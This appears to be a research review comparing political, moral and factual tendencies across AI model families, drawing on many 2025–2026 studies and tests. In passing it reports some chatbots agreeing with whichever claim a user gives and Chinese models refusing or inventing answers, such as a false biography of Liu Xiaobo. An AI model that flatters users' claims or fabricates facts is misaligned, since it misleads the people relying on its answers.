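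The name of the helpfulness score is misleading, because an average of separate ratings can't show whether the two sides got equal help. A model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50%, and so does a model that half-helps everyone. The tone score is valid only if both subjects in a pair deserve the same treatment. One pair sets systemic racism against rugged individualism, and there is good reason for a model's answers to differ when a user asks how good each of them is.

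Small differences between families also depend on the judge and the request. As a judge, GPT-5.5 ranked its own tone third among six leading models, while Gemini ranked GPT-5.5's tone last. Grok 4.3's tone was more consistent than Claude's when the request was to write a paragraph (47.2% against 29.2%), but far less consistent when the request began "Tell me how" (7.2% against 44.8%). However, all four judges gave Gemini and Claude the two best tone scores and gave Claude the lowest helpfulness score. Scores also vary between releases of the same family, so they don't yet amount to signatures.

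### Which differences carry over

The political lean that most models share is fairly consistent across different measures. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) tested the same models in four ways: how closely their wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, the slant of their policy recommendations, their tone about 290 public figures, and their answers to three political questionnaires. As a group, the chat models leaned left on all four. Base models leaned slightly left on the first three but were near the centre on the questionnaires, perhaps because their answers were often incoherent. In Rozado's combined ranking of 20 chat models from least to most biased, two sizes of Google's Gemma 1.1 came 1st and 16th, so even when the measures were combined, a model's family was a poor guide to its bias.

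Differences between families are less dependable. GPT and Grok appear in most of the recent tests, which makes them a useful comparison.

| Instrument | What it measures | Grok compared with GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices between US policies (Phan and colleagues) | Preference between listed options | Well to the right: +3.0 against −8.0, on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5 |
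| Neutral requests written by Claude (Chalkidis) | Default stance | Almost no difference in average distance from neutral |
| Slanted writing requests (Chalkidis) | Willingness to write what the user wants | More willing to play down climate change and to defend the strikes on Iran |
| Referendum votes (Barmettler) | Approval of specific changes | Far fewer yes votes: 6% against 48% |
| Opposing requests, on a test developed by Anthropic (Phan and colleagues) | Equal help for both sides | Less even-handed: 53% against 90% |

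Grok differs from GPT in four of the five rows, which is good evidence that the two behave differently. The evidence that Grok is consistently more conservative is weaker, because only the policy choices and the slanted requests point that way. It voted against progressive and conservative proposals alike, and the even-handedness score does not measure which side got more help. The rows also come from different releases of both families.

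GPT and Claude are harder to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0 on the policy scale, somewhat closer to the centre than GPT-5.5, but both scored 90% for even-handedness and their tone scores were within two points of each other. In the Swiss referendums, Claude Opus 4.6 voted yes 50% of the time, almost the same rate as GPT-5.4.

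## Where model families agree and differ on politics

GPT and Claude are hard to tell apart partly because most model families give similar answers to political questions. Barmettler compared leading models from 19 families on the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire. The average agreement score between two models was 92.3%, versus 88.6% between two politicians from the same Swiss party. Families differ clearly only on certain subjects and in certain kinds of task.

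### The lean that most families share

The model families share a left-of-centre position on most subjects. The models in Barmettler's study were significantly to the left in nine of Smartvote's 13 policy categories. The exceptions were security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and media.

Stephanie Brandl and colleagues found a similar lean in Denmark, according to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release. In tests from February and March 2026, they gave models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families statements from Danish voting-advice questionnaires. The answers placed every model at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

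The researchers also gave invented voters the answers of real candidates and asked chatbots to recommend parties to them. The chatbots recommended three parties too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some chatbots never recommended Venstre or the Conservatives as a first choice. A simple left-wing bias would not explain the excess recommendations for Liberal Alliance, so a model's own position does not reliably predict which party it will recommend.

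The Washington Post's June 2026 test used questions that Schaul based on research from Dartmouth and Stanford. The models answered through the developer interface, without personalisation and in no more than 30 words. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. If each model gave 30 answers, which would fit all these percentages, Claude and Grok differed by only one answer.

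*PoliticsBench*, the role-play benchmark, scores models from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven of its eight models averaged between 25 and 39 over the 20 scenarios. The eighth, Grok 4.1, averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero.

But the judging models gave a deliberately balanced text an average score of 15.5, so zero is not the benchmark's neutral point. Relative to that score, the seven models are only 9 to 23 points to the left, while Grok is 23 points to the right, a gap of about 3.4 standard errors. The benchmark therefore probably exaggerates the shared lean and makes Grok look more neutral than it is, although a single balanced text gives only a rough estimate of the centre. The paper also gives two other overall scores for Grok, −17.8 and −22.7, and all three scores put it to the right of every other model.

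Even chatbots built for conservatives can lean left. The Post also tested Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, and half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that researchers had found the opposite a few months earlier using two political quizzes. Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots on the Political Compass, and a Pew quiz placed it in the category furthest to the right. However, its answers changed between repeats on 42.5% of the questions. The two tests also used different answer formats and may have used different versions of Arya.

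Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a few outlets, all conservative-leaning. It still scored left of centre on both quizzes.

### Grok on migration, crime and gender

The Swedish study provides the most detail on how Grok differs from other families. Bruinsma and colleagues collected the texts between 30 July and 12 August 2026 from Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2512 and the model then behind ChatGPT. Following the IssueBench design, they combined the 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks and three wordings, which produced 148,302 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts by stance, but the researchers had not yet finished checking its labels against human ones.

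These are some of the largest differences under the neutral wording, on a scale from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (for it):

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Immediate deportation even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Repeal of the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
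| A third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

On average, the other five models supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals have opposing aims. This is probably because of how the requests were worded. The study's example of a "neutral" request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a favourable text. With this wording, no model wrote mostly critical texts on any of the 107 proposals.

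Grok also wrote purely favourable texts more often than any other model. They made up at least half of its output on 50 proposals, compared with two proposals for GPT. Its high scores on deportation and prison could partly reflect a tendency to argue for whatever the user proposes. That tendency can't explain its results on a third legal gender, where Grok more often argued against the proposal. Across all proposals with known party positions, Grok was further from the Left Party and closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats than any other model.

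In the paper, the Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. This supports a weaker claim than the Chalmers University of Technology press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), which places five of the six models near the middle of Swedish politics. The method also makes differences between parties hard to find. Each party's position on a proposal is scored −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be at least one point from every party on every proposal.

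Grok's difference on gender also appears in the Washington Post's test. The Decoder reports that 40% of Grok's answers overall contained only left-leaning arguments, but on trans rights it gave only right-leaning ones. Because the difference appears in both tests, gender is a good candidate for a Grok signature. However, both tests used Grok 4.3, so they don't show whether the difference persists across versions.

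The evidence from *PoliticsBench* is less clear on this subject. Grok 4.1 strongly opposed teaching gender theory in elementary schools, but the other seven models also leaned against it. Grok differed more on money and regulation. It opposed a $25 minimum wage and a carbon tax, while GPT supported both. Claude also opposed the $25 minimum wage, and DeepSeek also opposed the carbon tax.

Grok's scores varied more between scenarios than any other model's, with a standard deviation of 31 points, compared with 25 for DeepSeek and 8 for GPT. One reason may be Grok's distrust of government, a libertarian position that can score as liberal on surveillance and conservative on a carbon tax. The scoring formula treats deference to authority as conservative, so when Grok firmly defended privacy in a scenario about police cameras, one judge's ratings put it 15 to 21 points on the liberal side.

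### Choosing a candidate

The widest gap between two families comes from a test that told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which cites a TechCrunch article.

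Those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) takes the underlying counts from Convovo's public data. They cover 479 races, with three answers per model in each. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. The models are still very far apart when all 1,437 answers from each are counted, with GPT choosing the Democrat in 75% and Grok choosing the Republican in 66%.

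GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so neither model was simply choosing the likely winner.

Both models could search the web, but they drew on different sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of Grok's answers, and posts from X appeared in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok concentrated its searches on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to look up healthcare and abortion. Immigration and crime are also subjects on which Grok differed from the other models in Sweden.

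Without search, the models behaved very differently. In a sample of 30 races with the candidates named, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. In a larger test that asked about each of the 479 races three times, Grok refused every time in 441 races and GPT in 43, 林 reports. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is built into the model, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds.

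The conclusion about GPT is well supported. The conclusion about Grok is less certain, because a refusal does not show which candidate the model would have chosen, and three choices are too few to show a preference. The test also supplied the candidates' names and parties, which the original prompt did not, so search was not the only thing that changed. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers could not see or remove, so the 92% is a result for the model combined with its search tool and some unknown text.

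OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, which is not what people experience in ChatGPT. This is a fair point about ordinary use, since both consumer apps refused to answer the same question. But Parikh later got recommendations from the apps with simple prompts, and they largely matched the earlier ones. The objection also doesn't apply to products that other companies build on the developer interface, and it is no reason to doubt that the two models differ.

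### Whether the developer's country matters

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, argue that models tend to share the worldview of the companies and countries that make them. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the model that wrote it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labelled each figure with the causes that person supported or opposed, to average the ratings by cause.

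Models from Western countries were more favourable to people associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

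This comparison changes both the language and the developer's country, and the language alone had a considerable effect. Each model also rated its own text, so two models could write equally warm descriptions and still score them differently. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers on the study, which was published in a journal in 2026, said the effects may be relatively small when considered in isolation (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

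Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel on Swiss domestic policy and found no sign that the developer's country mattered (p = 0.872). All the models answered in German.

The two results could differ because the studies covered different subjects. A Chinese developer has little reason to care whether its model supports a Swiss minimum wage, but good reason to care what it writes about dissidents. If so, the developer's country should affect a model's answers on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government and make little difference on other subjects.

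*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used two broad surveys of values and morality to compare ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese reduced this tendency only slightly. On Taiwan's sovereignty, however, the developer's country made a large difference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on this issue, and every Chinese model failed its benchmark. Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, while GPT-5.2 had a perfect score in both, so the language of the question can't explain that gap. Röttger and colleagues had also found that Qwen differed from other families mainly on China.

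A Chinese model can follow Beijing's position on Taiwan without favouring China in general, so "geopolitics" is too broad a description of these subjects. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate economic and security policies, each described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave lower ratings when the supporter was China or Russia. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also rated those policies much lower when it had to justify its score.

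The subject does not fully explain the different results, because the studies also used different languages and model generations. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, finds that the prompt's language amplifies geopolitical bias, and Barmettler's Smartvote test used only German. A better test would ask the same models about Switzerland and Taiwan in both German and Chinese.

Models from the same country can also differ. Buyl and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was, and suggest this may reflect Qwen's international ambitions. Among the American models of 2024, Google's Gemini was the most progressive and Grok 1.5 the least, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models closer to Grok. In Sweden in 2026, however, Claude's profile was close to Gemini's, and Grok stood apart.

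### Why studies rank the families differently

Five families appear in three of the main tests, and no two of the tests put them in the same order.

| Family | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Schaul) | Average role-play score, where + is liberal (*PoliticsBench*) | Proposals with mostly balanced texts, out of 107 (Bruinsma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% | +29 | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | +37 | 11 |
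| Claude | 43% | +25 | 31 |
| Grok | 40% | −8 | 9 |
| Gemini | 7% | +28 | 43 |

Gemini's results differ most between the first two columns. The Post's measure combines the direction a model leans with whether it leaves out the other side, and Gemini scored low because it nearly always included both sides. In the role-play, it had to commit to a view, and its average was almost the same as GPT's. Without Gemini, the two tests rank the families in the same order, except that GPT and DeepSeek swap places.

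Length limits may help explain why GPT was so one-sided in the Post's test and so balanced in the Swedish study. The Post allowed 30 words, while the Swedish study allowed up to 1,024 tokens, enough for several paragraphs. A model that normally gives the other side's arguments later in its answer may have to leave them out of a very short one. But Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit can't be the whole reason.

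The mix of questions matters most for a family like Grok, which differs from the others on particular subjects. A model that takes conservative positions on migration, crime and gender and liberal ones on everything else will look liberal on a quiz where three in ten questions concern those subjects, but conservative if seven in ten do. In the Brookings test, Grok scored further right on the Political Compass than in earlier results, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

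Refusals can also remove a family from a ranking, as they did with Gemini on Smartvote. Gemini refused both Brookings quizzes.

The political centre also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that every model in a similar American test was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In Sweden, Grok was about equally close to the Social Democrats and to the conservative Moderates. The same answers can therefore place a model left of centre in one country and near the middle in another.

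Most rows of the table combine different releases of the same family. Gemini's figures come from 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Pro, and Claude's from Opus 4.8, 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.6. Only Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro appear in both the American and the Swedish writing tests, so for the other families a change of version may explain part of the difference between the two results.

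## Moral judgements and disputed facts

Model families could also differ in their moral judgements on matters that no party manifesto covers, such as how wrong it is to mock your own employer, or in what they present as true.

### Rating how wrong something is

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, holds that moral intuitions rest on separate foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In American surveys, liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally. A model's moral ratings can therefore hint at a political lean, even on questions that don't mention politics.

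Moral foundations vignettes are short scenes that each violate one of these foundations. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority scene, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six developers rate 116 vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A sample of Americans had rated the same scenes for an earlier study, so Kirgis could compare each model's ratings with their average.

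On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. A habit of picking high or low numbers would shift ratings for all six moral foundations the same way, so it can't explain this pattern. The gap between models and people was widest on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave the lowest ratings. When Kirgis mapped the models by their answers, every OpenAI model except the early GPT-3.5 Turbo fell into a cluster separate from all the other models. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average.

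The clustering of five OpenAI models is decent evidence of a signature, because they span several releases. The scoring method may have contributed to it, since Kirgis scored most of the OpenAI models from token probabilities and most other developers' models from ten repeated answers. But Kirgis also scored the xAI models from probabilities, and they did not fall in the same cluster. Kirgis suggests that loyalty scenes often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Kirgis compared them with only one human sample.

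More recent tests give less support to the idea that each family has its own moral profile. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, including one on moral foundations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were far apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity (another name for sanctity), though it gave no usable answer to 38% of the items across all seven questionnaires.

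*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of acts and turned the choices into chess-style ratings. The loyalty ratings ranged only from 997 to 1018. Qwen3-Max had the lowest and Qwen3.5-Flash shared the highest, so the Qwen family alone covered the whole range. By the usual chess formula, an option rated 21 points higher wins about 53% of the time.

Averages can also make models look more consistent, and more alike, than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two violations was worse. Averaged over six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, four of the five produced almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which violation came first changed a model's ranking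 or whether it had a consistent one. In one set, the swap moved physical harm from the top of Grok's ranking to second from the bottom. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with matching results in three of six comparisons. Wasson and colleagues read the answers from the first token, before any reasoning, so models that reason first might do better.

### When a "no" looks like a principle

Many moral tests ask for a yes or a no, and a preference for one of these words can look like a moral view. This invented example has two models that are equally undecided about sacrificing one person to save several:

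| Chance of backing the sacrifice | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no preference for either word | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model drawn to "no" | 10% | 90% | 50% |

A study that asked only whether the models approve of the sacrifice would find a 40-point moral difference between them, and asking only whether they oppose it would reverse that difference. Averaging the results from the two wordings gives a model's position, and subtracting one from the other measures its bias. For the second model, the bias is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1.

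Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured this bias on 20 established dilemmas, using ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials. Because the order of the options can also sway a model, Huang ran the questions both with "yes" first and with "no" first:

effect of the word = average of the two biases

effect of position = half the difference between them

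With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's figures imply a bias of about −0.49 when "no" came first. The average is −0.70 and half the difference is −0.21, so most of the bias came from the word itself rather than its position. Some of this model's answers were unreadable, so the exact size of the bias is less certain. With reasoning on, the bias shrank by 0.70.

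A model can pass this check and still be biased. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias was only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer, Luna showed a bias of +0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. A study that only balanced "approve" against "oppose" would have missed the second bias.

These biases can differ within a model family, so they do not identify it. Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased toward "no", while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 was biased toward the affirmative answer. The result of comparing Claude with GPT could therefore depend on the release and the wording.

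Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model record which course it chose. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The recorded decisions also closely tracked the models' ratings on numerical scales, with a median correlation of 0.87. So the models did have fairly stable positions on these dilemmas, which the yes-or-no format obscured. Ratings were much less sensitive to wording than yes-or-no answers, so this problem is less likely to affect Kirgis's results.

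### Choosing between two values

The clearest evidence of family differences in values comes from requests in which two good aims conflict. In one, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph, without caveats, promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had AI models write more than 410,000 such requests and collected answers from 12 models. For about 44,000 requests where the answers differed most, Claude Opus 4 listed the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others, and software then sorted these values into 26 categories.

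Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI models favoured efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok favoured emotional depth and critical thinking. The study included five Anthropic models and five OpenAI models, so it tests whether a pattern recurs within each of these families. It included only one Gemini model and one Grok model.

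The families did not differ clearly on "social equity and justice", the category closest to party politics. Their differences seem to be more about how to help a user than about which side to take. These differences may be smaller in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues selected requests on which the models disagreed. A Claude model also did the labelling, and it might detect some values more readily than others.

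*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) used forced choices between ten basic values to compare the priorities of eight models. All eight put security and universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, among their top three. Grok 4.1 Fast stood out by ranking self-direction second and by being the only model with power in its top five. This fits the libertarian streak that Grok 4.1 showed in the *PoliticsBench* role-plays. Among Google's models, Gemini ranked security first, while Gemma ranked universalism first.

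*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests models as agents that carry out tasks. In it, GPT-5.4 Mini ranked purity second and care fifth, the reverse of the usual order. If OpenAI models share a moral profile in questionnaires, that profile may not carry over to how they act when carrying out tasks.

### Telling an error from an opinion

A model that gets a fact wrong need not have a view on it. Whether a factual difference between families counts as an opinion depends on the kind of question:

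- **Settled facts**, such as the deadline for registering to vote in Ohio.
- **Disputed selection**, where both sides accept the individual facts but disagree about which ones matter. Voter ID laws are an example.
- **Facts that states dispute**, such as who owns Crimea, a question used in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026).

One way to tell whether two model families differ in stance or only in accuracy is to imagine correcting every false statement in their answers, using sources that both sides of the dispute accept. If the corrected answers still differ in which facts they include or whose claim they adopt, the families differ in stance.

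If a model's errors keep favouring one side, they may reflect a stance or only a lack of knowledge. To check, researchers can ask the model equally hard questions with no political stakes. A model that only lacks knowledge should do badly on those too.

### Settled facts

Two studies from 2026 compare the accuracy of the main American model families. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten US states. Forum AI, a company that evaluates how AI handles news, asked four chatbots 3,136 questions on politics, the economy, health and other subjects. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports both factual errors and political slant.

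| Family | Voting questions answered accurately and completely | News answers with at least one error | Direction of slanted news answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 89% | 9% | Left 16 times as often as right |
| Gemini | 84% | 25% | Left 5 times as often as right |
| Claude | 64% | 41% | Left 13 times as often as right |
| Grok | 66% | 43% | Right 4 times as often as left |

A model family's accuracy is a poor guide to its political slant. Claude and Grok were about equally accurate in both studies, but their slanted answers leaned in opposite directions. GPT made the fewest errors, and its slant was the most one-sided.

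GPT and Claude lean left by similar ratios, even though Claude's error rate is more than four times GPT's. This is evidence against the objection that GPT only looks left-wing because the facts favour the left. If that were the reason, Claude should lean left much less consistently than GPT.

GPT's 25-point lead over Claude on voting rules clearly reflects a difference in accuracy and is no evidence of an opinion, because all the models would give voters the same information if their errors about deadlines and ID requirements were corrected. The errors did not seem to support a political narrative either. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections, all six models usually refuted the claims, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. The researchers asked each question only once, so the small gap between GPT and Gemini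 could be chance.

Forum AI's error rates need more caution. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained an error, and nearly 52% of Grok's did. Anthropic responded by asking for the underlying data. Forum AI's own AI judges graded the answers and agreed with its experts 86% of the time. Forum AI's most prominent figure, a 90% chance of a flawed answer on the midterms, is not useful here because it combines errors, slant and citations of state-controlled media.

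Accuracy looks much higher in *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, where Suzgun, Shen and colleagues found that the strongest chatbots answered 94–96% of multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC news correctly. This is compatible with Forum AI's result because a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If answers make 20 factual claims each, and each claim has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of the answers will contain an error. A model family that writes longer answers will therefore look less accurate on Forum AI's measure, even if each of its claims is just as reliable.

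Some errors in Forum AI's data do lean in one direction. In a comparison of childcare costs, GPT, Claude and Gemini all made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual the United States is. One question can't establish a pattern, but repeated errors of this kind would be evidence that the three families share a lean.

### Silence and error in models from China

Government suppression can also make settled facts politically sensitive. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They aimed to ask each model every question 100 times.

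When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, from the GPT and Llama families, refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were evasive or made up. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

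The evidence on accuracy is less clear than on refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the non-Chinese range. But BaiChuan refused so often that, if the 8% is a share of all its responses, about a fifth of its actual answers were completely inaccurate.

To test whether the Chinese models were simply less capable, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss publicly. The gaps in refusals and answer length were much smaller on these questions, so lack of ability can't fully explain the refusals. Pan and Xu do not report the same comparison for inaccuracy, so the invented biography of Liu could reflect censorship, missing training data or both.

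China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to restrict political content, which is a plausible reason for the refusals, although the study can't prove it. All four Chinese models refused more often than the American ones, so refusal identifies a group of developers under the same rules more than any single family. The DeepSeek model dates from 2025, and the other three Chinese models date from 2023.

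### When the dispute is over which facts to include

An article on voter ID laws can be one-sided even if every statement in it is true, for example if it discusses fraud but leaves out turnout. Forum AI gave the chatbots two opposing prompts, one claiming that such laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it was given, while Claude and Gemini discussed both positions without taking a side. Grok's preference counts as a stance because correcting factual errors would not remove it. ChatGPT's answers look more like what Timoneda described, a habit of going along with the user. A single pair of prompts can illustrate this difference but is not enough to establish a signature.

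Models also disagree about whether leaving something out is inaccurate. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. When the researchers asked other models to judge the curriculum, OpenAI's o3 found no scientific falsehoods in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 objected that omitting two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy.

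In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such omissions. They paired factual accounts of 500 contested events with the distorted versions that governments or movements promote. Three judging models decided whether each answer was closer to the facts. If it was not, they graded it on a scale that distinguishes outright denial, softening the facts, and treating both versions as equally valid. The share of answers that were not closer to the facts ranged from 11% for Grok-3-mini to 32% for Mistral 7B.

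Part of that range probably reflects ignorance. One model, asked to describe the Soviet industrial accident of 1957, invented a dam failure. In fact, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym. The model's answer matches neither the facts nor the Soviet cover story of a minor accident, so the error doesn't reflect a stance. Mistral 7B is a small model and may well make many mistakes like this one.

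### When states dispute the fact

Beijing and Taipei accept no common source on whether Taiwan is a country, so an editor would have nothing to correct a model's answer against. Model families that answer this question differently therefore differ in stance. The editor could check answers to other questions about Taiwan, such as who holds office in Taipei.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, the benchmark that Qwen3 Max failed and GPT-5.2 passed, mixes both kinds of question. Its author is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and an answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. An answer fails if it uses the phrase "One China principle", even though a neutral account of Beijing's position might need it. The scores are good evidence that the two models take different positions, but they don't measure accuracy.

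Researchers can test a model for slant between countries without deciding which country is right. *Poli-Bias* (2026) presents pairs of legally equivalent conflicts in which only the country names differ. If the names are irrelevant to the legal question, a model should apply the same standards to both conflicts. Every model tested was less even-handed about countries in tension or active conflict than about fictional or uncontested ones.

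A model does not always favour its developer's country in a territorial dispute. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model strongly supported Korea's claim to the Dokdo islands, which Japan also claims. But neither the Chinese nor the Japanese model favoured its own side in the dispute over the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands.

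## Telling which model wrote a text

If model families take different positions, the positions in an answer might help identify the model that wrote it. Researchers have become very good at this task, called model attribution, but mostly by using features of the writing that have little to do with opinion.

The usual method treats attribution as a classification problem:

1. The researcher sends the same prompts to every candidate model and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. Because the prompts are identical, the subject of the question can't give the model away.
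2. Software learns from most of the labelled answers which features go with which model.
3. The researcher runs the software on the remaining answers and counts how often it names the right model.

An accuracy figure only means something next to the rate for guessing, which is 20% with five equally common candidates and 50% with two.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model to identify which model wrote each one. They built it on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, and was still right about half the time when given only the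 first token.

Four sizes of Qwen 2.5 were much harder to tell apart, with an accuracy of 59.8% compared with 25% for guessing. These models share most of their training, so we would expect this if a large part of the fingerprint belongs to the family. The temperature setting, which controls randomness, was only faintly detectable. A classifier was right 37.9% of the time when identifying which of five temperatures had produced one Llama model's answers.

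### Wording and content

Sun and colleagues also altered the answers in various ways and trained new classifiers on the altered versions, to find out which features mattered.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy for the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
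| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

The result for shuffled words shows that vocabulary is almost enough to identify these models. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often began with "based on the text" and used "the" and "and" less often than the other models.

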